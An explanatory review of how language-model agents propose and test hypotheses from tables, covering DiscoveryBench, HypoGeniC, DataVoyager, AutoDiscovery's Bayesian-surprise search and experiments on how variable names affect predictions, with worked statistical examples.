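# Scientific Hypotheses Generated by Language-Model Agents from Tabular Data, and How to Judge Their Quality

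## Hypotheses drawn from a table of data

Much scientific data comes in tables. Each row is one observation (a patient, a country, a galaxy), and each column is a variable that researchers measured or calculated for every row. A data-driven hypothesis states that certain variables are related in a particular way under certain conditions, and anyone who has the table can check the hypothesis against it. People used to work out such hypotheses with statistical software. Over the past few years, researchers have built systems around large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. A discovery agent is one such system that proposes hypotheses about a table and tests them by writing and running code.

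### What a table offers, and what an agent adds

Every column in a table has a name as well as values, and a well-kept dataset comes with a description of what each name means. *Position* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the National Longitudinal Surveys in the United States. The column DISSAVED marks people who took more out of their savings than they put in, and SAMESAVE marks people whose savings did not change or who had none. A statistics package processes both columns only as numbers, but someone who reads the descriptions can connect them with "time preference", the weight people give to the present over the future, and then guess that time preference is linked to body-mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). DataVoyager, a demonstration system that the same researchers built on the language model GPT-4, identified the two columns as measures of time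 preference.

Given the column names, a model that only answers in text can list plausible relationships and perhaps write some code to test them. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, put such assistants at level 1 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5: the model has no contact with the data, and a person has to run and check whatever it suggests. At level 2, the system can access the database and a code interpreter, and it uses the results. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, sees this interaction, rather than language generation itself, as the important development: an agent breaks a goal into subtasks, runs software, inspects the intermediate output, finds errors and changes its plan.

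In the DataVoyager demonstration, the correlation between dissaving and BMI was −0.031, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Text alone would not have shown that the plausible guess of a link between the two had more or less failed. DataVoyager then tested for an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, and found that the association was stronger for men (a coefficient of about 0.5, statistically significant).

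The model that generates hypotheses seldom receives the whole table. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a system in which the model receives a list of the columns, the distribution of values in each, and a sample of rows. It also receives a description of the tests that the rest of the system can run, which keeps it from proposing hypotheses that can't be tested on that dataset.

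### The form of a data-driven hypothesis

The most explicit definition comes with DiscoveryBench, a set of test tasks built largely from published studies. Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVERYBENCH*, define a data-driven hypothesis as a declarative sentence about the world whose truth value a given dataset allows one to infer. They write it as

h = ψ(c, v, r)

where c is the context, v the variables and r the relationship. The context sets the limits within which the sentence should hold, such as "men over the age of 30"; if it is missing, the sentence covers the whole dataset. The variables include one target, the outcome of interest, and one or more independent variables. The relationship might be "inversely proportional", "quadratic" or "higher in one group than in the other". The function ψ does nothing more than turn the three parts into a sentence: under context c,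 variables v have relationship r.

This is modest as theory but useful in practice. It makes vague hypotheses easier to spot, since a sentence like "kidney function matters for blood pressure treatment" names some variables but leaves the other two parts nearly empty. It can also be used to pose questions, by hiding one part and asking an agent to find it from the data and the remaining parts.

A verification procedure, V_D, takes a hypothesis and returns either "supported" or "unsupported". In DiscoveryBench, the procedure can be almost any Python program, from a single correlation to a long sequence of cleaning, merging and regression. The subscript D stands for the dataset, and "supported" means only that this dataset supports the hypothesis under the particular program used. A different dataset or a more careful analysis of the same one can reverse the verdict.

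### A worked example

Suppose that a table holds 400 patients with high blood pressure. Half took a drug and half did not, and within each half 100 patients had normal kidneys and 100 had impaired kidneys. The average fall in blood pressure over the study, in each cell of 100, was:

| | Normal kidneys | Impaired kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 5 | 5 |
| Drug | 5 | 15 |

The average fall was (5 + 15)/2 = 10 units in patients on the drug and (5 + 5)/2 = 5 units in the others, so the average drug effect is 10 − 5 = 5 units. But the effect is 5 − 5 = 0 in patients with normal kidneys and 15 − 5 = 10 in those with impaired kidneys. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 10 − 0 = 10.

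So the average of 5 is calculated correctly, but it doesn't describe the drug's effect on any patient. It also depends on which patients are in the table. If only one patient in ten had impaired kidneys, in both halves of the study, the average drug effect would shrink to 1 while the interaction stayed at 10.

An agent would usually get at this through a regression. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) describes one called HypAgent, which uses a language model to suggest variables that might change a relationship and then fits an equation with a product term. For the blood-pressure table the equation is

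fall = β₀ + β₁ · drug + β₂ · impaired + β₃ · (drug × impaired)

with drug and impaired equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. The four cells give β₀ = 5, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0 and β₃ = 10. A hasty reader could look at β₁, see a zero and conclude that the drug does nothing, but β₁ is only its effect in patients with normal kidneys. Without the product term the regression would credit 5 units to the drug and 5 to impaired kidneys, and would predict a fall of 12.5 in the cell where the table has 15.

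In the DiscoveryBench formalism the finding reads:

- c: the 400 patients, over the period of the study
- v: fall in blood pressure (the target), drug, kidney function
- r: the drug adds 10 units to the fall if the kidneys are impaired, and nothing if they are normal

The same hypothesis can be divided in more than one way. "Patients with impaired kidneys" could move into the context, which leaves a simpler relationship between the drug and blood pressure but drops the claim about everyone else. The benchmark's first version, *DISCOVERYBENCH* (2024), allows for such cases by letting sub-hypotheses combine through "and" and "or" and computing the overall verdict from the verdicts on the parts.

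The outcome of one hypothesis can also be an input to another. The column for impaired kidneys was probably calculated, since clinicians commonly estimate kidney function from blood creatinine, age and sex. That estimate is then an input to the hypothesis about the drug. *DISCOVERYBENCH* represents this as a tree of variables, with the final target at the root, intermediate outcomes below it, and variables that are not broken down further at the leaves. In its example, a galaxy's visibility depends on its distance and colour, and its colour depends on its size and the density of its stars, so the tree also yields a hypothesis that links size and density directly to visibility. The table may lack the intermediate columns. An agent that has only creatinine, age and sex must estimate kidney function before it can find the interaction, and each missing step of this kind makes the search harder.

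### Chance, cause and data held back

Patients vary, so a difference of 10 units between cells might be due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no relationship. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. In the example, if individual falls have a standard deviation of 10 units, the interaction of 10 is five times its standard error and p is less than one in a million. With a standard deviation of 50, the same interaction gives p of about 0.3, which is almost no evidence of an interaction. Researchers have to test the interaction itself, because finding a significant drug effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not establish that the two effects differ.

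A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a result, but it doesn't rule out errors in the analysis. In one DiscoveryBench task, an agent had to determine how the rate at which body elongation evolves relates to the rate at which new species form. It reported a significant positive relationship, with p of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. An analysis that considered several predictors together gave the correct answer, which was no significant relationship. Majumder and colleagues attributed the error to agents settling for the simpler analysis. The agent's result was a false positive, a relationship declared real that is due to chance or, as here, to faulty analysis.

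Even a sound association may not be causal. Freitas (2006), in *Are We Really Discovering “Interesting” Knowledge From Data?*, recalls that in 1910 Richmond, Virginia, had a higher death rate from tuberculosis than New York City, yet lower rates among both white and non-white residents. The comparison reversed because the two cities had different proportions of white and non-white residents. A variable that distorts a comparison in this way is called a confounder. HypAgent looks for confounders among the columns closely associated with its candidate variable, recomputes the effect adjusting for them, and does not accept the claim if the effect disappears. This check is sensible, but no agent can adjust for a column that the table lacks. In the blood-pressure example, the causal reading depends heavily on whether patients were given the drug at random or by a doctor's choice, which we could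 learn only from the dataset's description.

Exploration means looking through data for hypotheses, and confirmation means testing a hypothesis that was fixed beforehand. An agent that notices the kidney effect in 400 patients and then "tests" it on the same 400 has only explored. If it tries twenty independent relationships, none of them real, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is about 64%. The usual remedy is to set aside some of the data, say half the patients, before the agent starts, and to use it only to test the hypothesis the agent forms on the rest. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar when it gives a language model the finished hypotheses and measures how accurately the model predicts the outcomes of test samples. Held-out data protects well against chance findings but poorly against confounding, because a confounder will normally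 affect the reserved rows too.

Prediction of this sort is also the common measure of explanatory power, which is how well a hypothesis accounts for a phenomenon. Liu and colleagues separate explaining a phenomenon from proposing research projects, though the two tasks often share a name. For example, "the drug works only in patients with impaired kidneys" is a hypothesis, whereas "run a trial in kidney patients" is a project. They want explanatory power to come first because novelty has scientific value only once a hypothesis explains something. Predicting a phenomenon, however, explains it only in a thin sense. In *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, Langley and Zytkow (1988) contrast the ideal gas law, which describes how temperature, volume and pressure are related, with the kinetic theory of gases, which accounts for that pattern by analogy with colliding balls. Most sentences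 of the form ψ(c, v, r) are closer to the gas law. The blood-pressure hypothesis, for example, predicts well but offers no reason why kidneys should matter.

### Programs before language models

Computers were searching tables for regularities decades before language models. BACON, a series of programs that Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the late 1970s, looked for equations by combining columns. If two columns rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. It then treated the result as a new column. For planets at distances D of 1, 4 and 9 with orbital periods P of 1, 8 and 27, it takes three such steps (D/P, D²/P, D³/P²) to reach a constant, which is Kepler's third law. King considers BACON important because it broke part of discovery into operations that a machine could carry out. But the program started with the right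 columns, whereas *Prediction and Inference* (2024) points out that Kepler had to guess them. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, adds that BACON's developers had made up those planetary figures to fit the law, and that they gave the program the sines of the angles for the law of refraction. Later data-mining programs found too many patterns. They produced thousands of if-then rules and ranked them with "interestingness measures", formulas based mostly on counts, such as how much more often two conditions occur together than they would by chance. Freitas put the number of these measures at more than 50 and reported a test of 39 of them on hepatitis data, in which the best correlation with a user's actual interest was 0.48. Other experiments found higher correlations on some datasets, but no measure did consistently well. The formulas didn't take into account what the columns meant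 or what the user already knew, and a language model can supply at least some of that knowledge from the text it learned from.

### Five questions in one

One data-mining project extracted the rule "men don't give birth" from a census. The rule is accurate and easy to check, but useless. In another project, the user found only 220 of 29,050 rules interesting or unexpected. Judging a hypothesis evidently involves several criteria, and researchers divide them differently. *A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) lists novelty, relevance, feasibility, significance and clarity. A University of Regina summary of an older data-mining survey gives nine criteria, and distinguishes a novel pattern, which a person did not know and could not infer, from a surprising one, which contradicts what the person believed.

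For hypotheses from a table, five questions cover most of the ground, and the blood-pressure case shows how far apart the answers can be:

- Is it true? The extra fall of 10 units should turn up in patients outside the table.
- Is it testable? Some stated and feasible procedure must be able to show it false. Here a trial could.
- Is it new? The effect may be new to the agent and familiar to every kidney specialist.
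- Is it important? That depends on whether doctors would prescribe differently if they knew.
- Is it worth its cost? Another regression costs next to nothing, while a trial takes patients, money and perhaps years that could have gone to a different hypothesis.

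## How language-model agents propose and search for hypotheses

A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs of variables and 1,140 triples, and the number of possible hypotheses grows quickly once an agent can also limit a hypothesis to some of the rows or combine columns into new ones. One test takes little computation, but there are too many to run them all, so an agent needs a way to choose what to test next. Existing systems choose in roughly four ways. Some ask a language model for a list of hypotheses in a single prompt, some replace the hypotheses that predict badly, some start from a research question that a person supplies, and a few search the table without a question.

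### A single prompt

The simplest method is to put the table into a prompt and ask the model for hypotheses. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) does this with artificial tables of 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns, small enough for the model to read whole. The prompt instructs the model to write 20 statements about patterns and relationships and to avoid any generalization that even one record contradicts. Code then checks the statements.

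For a larger table, the prompt holds a summary and a few sample rows instead of all the data. In the workflow of *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026), the model uses these to propose rules that relate columns, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts. It writes each rule as a short program that returns true or false for every row. Ordinary code then tests every rule on the full table, not just the sample rows.

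Such a prompt would present the blood-pressure table from the worked example as three column names, an average fall of 7.5 units and perhaps ten patients. Ten patients could hardly reveal the interaction between drug and kidney function, so if the model proposed it, the idea would come from text about kidneys in its training data. A single prompt takes little compute and often produces sensible hypotheses, but it gives the model no way to learn from the ones that fail.

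### Refinement against labelled examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, use the failures to generate new hypotheses. Their algorithm, HypoGeniC, needs examples that come with the right answer, such as hotel reviews marked genuine or fictitious. It keeps a bank of hypotheses and works as follows:

1. The model reads a few examples and writes the first hypotheses.
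2. For each further example, the model predicts the answer several times, each time with the help of one of the highest-scoring hypotheses in the bank.
3. The algorithm updates the score of each hypothesis it used. If enough of them gave a wrong prediction, the example goes into a pool of failures.
4. When the pool is full, the model writes new hypotheses to account for the failures. The bank keeps the highest-scoring hypotheses, old or new, and the pool starts again from empty.

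The score, or reward, is

r = (share of correct predictions) + α · √(ln t / n)

where n is the number of examples used so far to test this hypothesis, t is the number of examples processed in total, and α sets the weight of the second term. The formula comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. The second term is a bonus for hypotheses with few tests. With α = 0.5 and t = 50, a hypothesis that was right in 35 of 50 cases scores 0.70 + 0.14 = 0.84. One that was right in 3 of 5 scores 0.60 + 0.44 = 1.04, so it ranks higher until more tests settle how good it is.

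Zhou and colleagues gave their algorithm, HypoGeniC, 200 examples per task and tested the resulting hypotheses on 300 others. Compared with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees three examples and answers directly, HypoGeniC improved accuracy by 13.9% on hotel reviews, by 3.3% on guessing which of two headlines drew more clicks, and by 24.9% on guessing which of two tweets spread further. The last figure is inflated because one model's safety filter interfered with few-shot prompting. Only the fourth task resembled a table. It listed a customer's age, height, clothing colours and so on, and the hidden rule was that the shoes match the shirt. HypoGeniC predicted every case correctly.

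In this method the model both writes and applies the hypotheses, so a good score may partly reflect what it already knew about hotel reviews. Zhou and colleagues gave one model's hypotheses to another and got fairly consistent results, which eases this concern, though both models had presumably learned from similar text. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) addresses the problem more directly by running three methods with and without the examples: HypoGeniC, a single prompt, and an intermediate method in which the model revises its own hypotheses and a score ranks them.

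A hypothesis that fits one dataset closely may fail on the next. *Literature Meets Data* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds published research to HypoGeniC in two ways. In HypoRefine, the model writes its first hypotheses from both examples and paper summaries, then revises each new batch in rounds that alternate between the papers and the examples that the hypotheses got wrong. The union method builds one bank from the literature and one from the data, removes near-duplicates and takes half of the final bank from each. This keeps literature-based hypotheses in the bank, whereas HypoGeniC's reward sometimes removes them because it measures only fit to the data at hand. On data from new sources, the combination was 3.37% more accurate than data-driven hypotheses alone and 15.75% more accurate than literature-based ones alone, so the data apparently contributed more than the papers.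 When people used the hypotheses, their accuracy rose by 7.44% at detecting deception and by 14.19% at recognizing AI-generated text. Liu and colleagues again found that combining literature and data worked best on the real datasets in the larger HypoBench collection.

### Agents that start from a research question

HypoGeniC needs a labelled outcome and never runs a regression. A goal-driven agent instead receives a question in ordinary language and writes its own analysis. *Data-driven Discovery with Large Generative Models* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2024) describes one such agent, DataVoyager, which divides this work among several copies of GPT-4 with different instructions. A planner turns the question into sub-tasks. A programmer transforms the data and writes code, or calls ready-made functions that are less likely to fail. A data expert interprets the output, a critic comments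 on the methods, and a person can step in through a fifth role, the user proxy. For the question about time preference and BMI, the programmer added product terms between time preference and demographic variables.

Giving the agent a question narrows the search greatly, and the person who asks it has usually already decided that the answer would matter. But the agent then looks only where somebody thought to look. Majumder and colleagues also warn that a search towards a fixed goal can stop at a local optimum, a hypothesis that is better than its close variants but worse than one further away. DataVoyager can run without a question too, in which case the planner writes its own plan for exploring the dataset, but this leaves open what should count as a promising result.

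### Search without a question

HypAgent, the system in *Searching for What Matters*, receives a table and an outcome but no hint about which other variables to investigate. In each cycle, the model proposes several directions, eliminates the weak ones with quick analyses on a sample of rows, and queries the full dataset to turn the best direction into a specific hypothesis. HypAgent then residualizes the outcome, meaning it subtracts what the accepted hypothesis already explains. In the blood-pressure table, it would remove the extra 10 units from treated patients with impaired kidneys, and the next cycle would look for what explains the remaining differences between patients.

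The system in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* uses its list of accepted hypotheses to guide the search. It prompts the model for a new hypothesis that is both plausible and novel, where novelty means distance from those on the list. The system relies on the model's implicit judgment of plausibility and novelty rather than calculating either.

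*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) also works without a chosen outcome. It searches for results that change the language model's own belief about a hypothesis. The researchers wanted a more definite guide than diversity or "interestingness" scores. Diversity alone helps little in a huge space where most regions hold nothing of value, and interestingness scores imitate a human judgement on which scientists often disagree. They chose belief change partly because earlier research by Shi and Evans had linked surprising combinations of ideas to scientific impact.

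### How AutoDiscovery tests one hypothesis

AutoDiscovery takes a dataset, a description of it and a budget, which is the number of hypotheses to test. As in DataVoyager, most of the roles are copies of a language model with different instructions:

- The experiment generator proposes an analysis in plain words. Its instructions encourage it to combine columns, try complex statistical models and look at subsets of the data.
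- The hypothesis generator predicts the outcome of that analysis, stated as a context, variables and a relationship.
- The programmer writes Python code, and an ordinary program executes it.
- The analyst interprets the output, with help from an image analyst that describes any plots. If the code failed, it goes back to the programmer, who has six attempts in all.
- The reviewer compares the result with the original plan. If the two don't match, a reviser can repair the plan once.
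- The belief agent judges whether the hypothesis is true, before and after the results come in.

Here the experiment comes before the hypothesis, the reverse of the textbook order. This is practical because a hypothesis that predicts the outcome of a planned analysis already comes with a test. In the original experiments, each hypothesis took 75 seconds on average.

### Surprise as a number

Bayesian surprise is how much an observer's belief changes after seeing the evidence. In AutoDiscovery, the observer is the language model. AutoDiscovery asks the model n times whether a hypothesis is true or false, using a setting that lets its answers vary, so a doubtful hypothesis gets a mixture of both. The model's "belief" is essentially how often it answers "true". After the experiment, AutoDiscovery adds the results to the prompt and asks another n times to measure the belief again.

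Let θ be the probability, in the model's view, that the data support the hypothesis. A Beta distribution describes the uncertainty about θ. It has two parameters, a and b, its mean is a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as a + b grows. The calculation starts from Beta(1, 1), under which every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each "true" adds 1 to a and each "false" adds 1 to b. With k₁ "true" answers before the evidence and k₂ after it, this gives

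before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

The second distribution contains both rounds of answers, so the earlier belief still counts after the experiment. Take n = 30, the number used with the model GPT-4o, and suppose that the model answers "true" 24 times before the evidence and 3 times after it:

| | "True" answers | Belief | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
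| Before the evidence | 24 of 30 | Beta(25, 7) | 25/32 = 0.78 |
| After the evidence | 3 of 30 | Beta(28, 34) | 28/62 = 0.45 |

Agarwal and colleagues define Bayesian surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one:

D = ∫ p_after(θ) · ln [p_after(θ) / p_before(θ)] dθ

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as the later one moves to values that the earlier one made improbable. For two Beta distributions the integral has an exact solution. In the example it is

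D = ln [B(25, 7) / B(28, 34)] + 3ψ(28) + 27ψ(34) − 30ψ(62) ≈ 26.40 − 18.82 ≈ 7.6

where B is the beta function and ψ the digamma function, both standard in statistical software. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. Since e^7.6 is about 2,000, the values of θ that the model now favours have become, on a geometric average, some 2,000 times more probable than they were before.

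AutoDiscovery records a surprise only when the divergence is large and the mean reaches or crosses 0.5, so that the model no longer leans the same way. The example qualifies because the mean fell from 0.78 to 0.45, and the search receives a reward of 1. It would have received 0 if the mean had stayed above 0.5.

Under this rule, the reward can be 0 for a large divergence and full for a small one. If the model had answered "true" 7 times after the evidence instead of 3, the mean would have ended at 0.52 and the reward would have been 0, despite a divergence of 5.1 nats. With 16 "true" answers before the evidence and 13 after, the mean moves only from 0.53 to 0.48, a divergence of about 0.2 nats, but the model earns the full reward. Very firm beliefs are also hard to overturn. If all 30 answers were "true" beforehand, the mean falls to 0.5 only if all 30 are "false" afterwards.

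### The tree search

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis is the child of an earlier one that helped suggest it. In the blood-pressure data, "the drug lowers blood pressure" might have the child "the drug lowers blood pressure only if the kidneys are impaired", which might have its own children about age or dose. AutoDiscovery builds the tree using a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four phases until the budget runs out.

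*Selection* decides where in the tree to add the next hypothesis. For each hypothesis H, AutoDiscovery calculates an upper confidence bound, known as UCT:

UCT(H) = (surprises at H and below it) / N(H) + C · √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H))

N(H) is the number of visits to H and everything below it, N(parent) is the same count for H's parent, and C is a constant. The formula has the same structure as HypoGeniC's reward. The first term favours branches that have often produced surprises, and the second favours branches with few visits. Suppose C = 1 and the parent has had 40 visits. A child with 8 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.40 + 0.61 = 1.01, while a child with 1 surprise in 5 visits scores 0.20 + 1.21 = 1.41, so the search chooses the second. With C = 0, it would always choose the child with the higher proportion of surprises.

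*Expansion* adds a new hypothesis. The model reads the experiments and results on the path from the root of the tree to the selected hypothesis and proposes a follow-up experiment. Since a model could propose follow-ups almost without end, a rule called progressive widening limits them. After N visits, a hypothesis gets a new child only if it has fewer than k · N^α children. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, a hypothesis can have three children after 9 visits and four after 16. Once a hypothesis reaches this limit, the search moves to its child with the highest UCT and applies the rule there.

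*Execution* runs the experiment and calculates the surprise. *Backpropagation* then adds the visit and the reward to the totals for every hypothesis on the path back to the root. The search can therefore explore further from an unsurprising hypothesis because its children were surprising.

After the search, AutoDiscovery removes duplicates. It converts each hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups nearby hypotheses step by step into larger clusters. Before each merger, GPT-4o compares a representative hypothesis from each cluster and answers repeatedly whether their contexts, variables and relationships are equivalent. The clusters merge only if more than 70% of the answers are "yes". Annotators checked 120 pairs that the procedure had grouped together and judged about 91% to be duplicates.

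### What the search found

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses per dataset. They compared it with four other searches that used the same agents, budget and definition of surprise. One proposed each hypothesis independently, and another proposed them in a single chain. Greedy search used the tree with C = 0, and beam search kept the best eight hypotheses at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprising hypotheses than these baselines and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. It also kept finding them at a nearly constant rate until the budget ran out, while the other searches slowed.

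AutoDiscovery's margin over the best alternative was modest and depended on the model. With o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, AutoDiscovery and greedy search did equally well. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that such a model repeats itself less, so the search has less to correct. They also tried a program that enumerated up to a million contexts and ran simple statistics on them in under ten minutes. It used a language model only to phrase the results and judge how surprising they were. The program averaged 109 distinct surprises, but its findings were shallow and it needed some manual adjustment for each dataset.

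These are counts of changed beliefs. More of the surprises went from supported to unsupported than the reverse, so a typical "discovery" was a plausible expectation that the data did not support. Such a result can be useful, but it is not a newly found relationship.

### The revisions of February 2026

In February 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) opened a hosted version to researchers, described in its *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), and Agarwal and colleagues added a list of revisions to their paper. Several concern the questions put to the model. When the only choices are "true" and "false", a model that moderately favours a hypothesis may answer "true" nearly every time instead of in proportion to its belief, which makes the belief look stronger than it is. The revised version offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

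The model can now also abstain. Mixed evidence and no evidence both put the mean near 0.5, but mixed evidence should give a narrow distribution and no evidence a wide one. An abstention adds nothing to a or b, so the distribution stays wide when the model has little evidence.

The revisions kept the explicit Bayesian update and added an experiment to justify it. GPT-4o's initial belief in the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" was 0.96. The researchers then showed it 25 statements in favour and 25 against. When they simply asked the model for its updated belief, it answered 0.51, as if its initial belief no longer counted. The formula that pools both rounds of answers gave 0.74. This is one artificial case with one model, but it shows why asking the model for its final belief can be a poor substitute for the calculation. The revisions also added a setting, the evidence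 weight, that lets researchers decide how much the second round counts.

The revisions also based the reward on the shift in the mean instead of the divergence, because the shift is easier to interpret and worked just as well for the search. They made the reward continuous because the earlier reward of 0 or 1 discarded information about hypotheses close to the threshold. In the worked example, the mean shifts by 0.33. The largest possible shift with 30 answers, equal weights and abstention allowed is about 0.70, so the example scores about 0.47 on the normalized scale that the revisions introduced.

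The last group of changes made the search deeper and faster. Progressive widening had produced broad, shallow trees, and hypotheses near the root tend to be simple. At each step, the search now compares a hypothesis with its children and moves down whenever a child has a higher UCT, which produces longer chains and more complex hypotheses. To avoid narrowing the search too early, AutoDiscovery first tries eight starting points. It also tests several hypotheses at once. On two cancer datasets, testing 500 hypotheses in parallel took roughly eight hours, about as long as testing 100 in sequence.

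### Beliefs that change during the search

The revised version still measured each surprise against what the model believed before the search began. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, June 2026) argued that this overstates progress. Suppose AutoDiscovery has found that the drug works only in patients with impaired kidneys. The hypothesis that it works better in patients with high creatinine, a sign of impaired kidneys, now follows almost directly. But a model that hasn't been told the first result may be surprised again, and the search then collects a second reward for much the same finding.

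As a check on whether this happened in practice, experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed 50 hypotheses each, together with the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their outcomes. The experts changed their beliefs in about half the cases. Among the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had rated as surprising, they considered the earlier results informative for 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

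The proposed fix updates the model's belief before each new test by adding earlier hypotheses and their experimental results to the prompt for the first round of questions. Over five datasets, with three runs of 200 hypotheses on each, the original method produced an average of 85.1 surprises per run. Including the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses in the prompt reduced that average by 31.8. Including the whole history reduced it by 28.2 and made the prompts much longer.

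Agarwal and colleagues call 37.5% of the original surprises spurious, which is a net figure. The updated beliefs removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones, equal to 16% of the original number, where earlier results had misled the model.

Better measurement did not improve the search by itself. When the researchers merely replaced the old reward with the new one, AutoDiscovery explored different hypotheses but ended up with almost the same number of genuine surprises. They then changed how it picks among the candidates that the model has proposed:

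- A filter drops a candidate if the earlier results alone shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, since those results probably give away the answer.
- From the remaining candidates, the search picks the one least similar to its nearest neighbours among the earlier hypotheses.
- The removal of duplicates now takes place during the search instead of at the end.

The three checks overlap only partly. The negation of an unusual hypothesis is also unusual, so it passes the similarity test, but the filter removes it because the result for the original hypothesis already settles it. A repeat of an unsurprising hypothesis passes the filter because the model's belief has no room to change, and only duplicate removal catches it.

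In runs of 500 hypotheses, the full method found 30.6% more surprises under updated beliefs than the standard search did, or about 41 more per run. The advantage was 13.4% when the standard search also removed duplicates early, so roughly half of the gain came from that step. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the same model with the same 25 neighbours both filtered the candidates and counted the surprises. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can discard hypotheses that deserve a second look. It also makes the search less likely to run a related test that might expose an early false positive.

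### Surprise from ignorance and from error

Even with updated beliefs, the measure is still relative to one language model. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) shows this with a dataset on hurricanes, their names and the deaths they caused. AutoDiscovery gave high scores to hypotheses that the evidence had mostly weakened, because a sharp fall in belief counts as much as a sharp rise. A high score means that the model's belief changed, but the result may not change how anyone understands hurricanes.

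A result can score as surprising because the model lacked information that specialists have had for decades. The option to abstain reveals this gap, but the reward doesn't penalize it. If the model abstains from all 30 questions about an obscure fish, its belief stays at Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5. If it then answers "definitely true" 30 times after a clear result, the mean rises to 31/32, a shift of 0.47. That is more than the 0.33 in the worked example, where the model reversed a definite initial belief. Whether people would also find the result surprising is therefore a separate empirical question.

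AutoDiscovery can also reward a mistake in the analysis. The false positive on body elongation, for example, came from too simple an analysis. A model that had given the relationship a low probability would probably raise it after seeing so small a p-value, and AutoDiscovery would reward that change. The reviewer is supposed to catch faulty experiments, and annotators on the research team judged about 98% of 175 experiments on the BMI dataset to be valid and faithfully carried out. But they checked whether the experiment could test the hypothesis and whether the code followed the plan, and a regression that leaves out an important variable can pass both checks. Chance can also produce surprising results, particularly when one search tests 500 hypotheses on the same rows, and the reward doesn't correct for the number of tests.

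## Experiments on what variable names contribute

An agent that proposes "the drug works better in patients with impaired kidneys" may have found the pattern in the values, or it may have recognized the column names and drawn on what it learned about kidneys from its training text. On a normal table, both routes tend to lead to the same hypothesis because the names and values describe the same patients. To find out which route the agent took, researchers hide or swap the names while keeping the values, or alter the values until they contradict the names.

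### The same tables under different names

*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most comprehensive experiment of this kind. It tested five language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B) on 20 datasets from nine domains, including geotechnical engineering, chemistry and biomedicine. Each prompt contained up to 100 example rows with the outcome filled in and one row without it. The model had to reply with a single number for the missing outcome, without running code or reasoning at length first.

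The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average outcome, and negative for anything worse. The researchers used the condition without names as the baseline and calculated how much each kind of name changed the median R². With five example rows, the results were:

| Condition | What the model saw | Change in median R² |
|---|---|---|
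| Absent names | Values only, with a generic label for the outcome | 0 (baseline) |
| Correct names | Each value with its own name | +0.343 |
| Rescaled values | Correct names, but each column multiplied or divided by a hidden factor of 5 to 32 | +0.234 |
| Shuffled names | Names from the same table, each on the wrong column | +0.046 |
| Cross-domain names | Names from an unrelated dataset | −0.063 |

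Shuffled names still reveal the table's subject, such as concrete beams, but this information helped the models very little. They benefited from having each value matched to its correct name, which Ma and colleagues call semantic grounding. Rescaling the values preserves that match but makes the magnitudes implausible, and it removed about a third of the gain. So the models apparently used names partly to judge how large a value should be, and more to judge what role each variable plays.

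Most of the improvement came from the names of the inputs. Adding the name of the outcome contributed only a further 0.009. An instruction to treat the names as informative added 0.014, and a further request to think about causes added nothing measurable, so the models were evidently already using the names. With reasoning switched on, the two models that show their reasoning in full used about one specialist term per answer without names, and 13 and 17 with them.

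However, names were a poor substitute for data. With correct names but no example rows, the median R² was −0.335. Domain knowledge may be enough to predict that a deeper beam is stiffer, but not how stiff the beams in this table are. With five examples, the median rose to 0.346, compared with roughly zero for the same models without names and −0.081 for three conventional machine-learning methods. With 100 examples, correct names added only 0.04, and the conventional methods scored nearly as high as the language models (0.846 against 0.865).

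The models' memory of the tables is unlikely to explain much here, since six of the datasets were released after all five models had been trained and eleven others had never been public. With five examples, the language models still outperformed conventional methods on all six of the later datasets. They may well have memorized the relationships between variables, because general knowledge about beams or drugs is what a good variable name should help a model use.

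### When names and examples conflict

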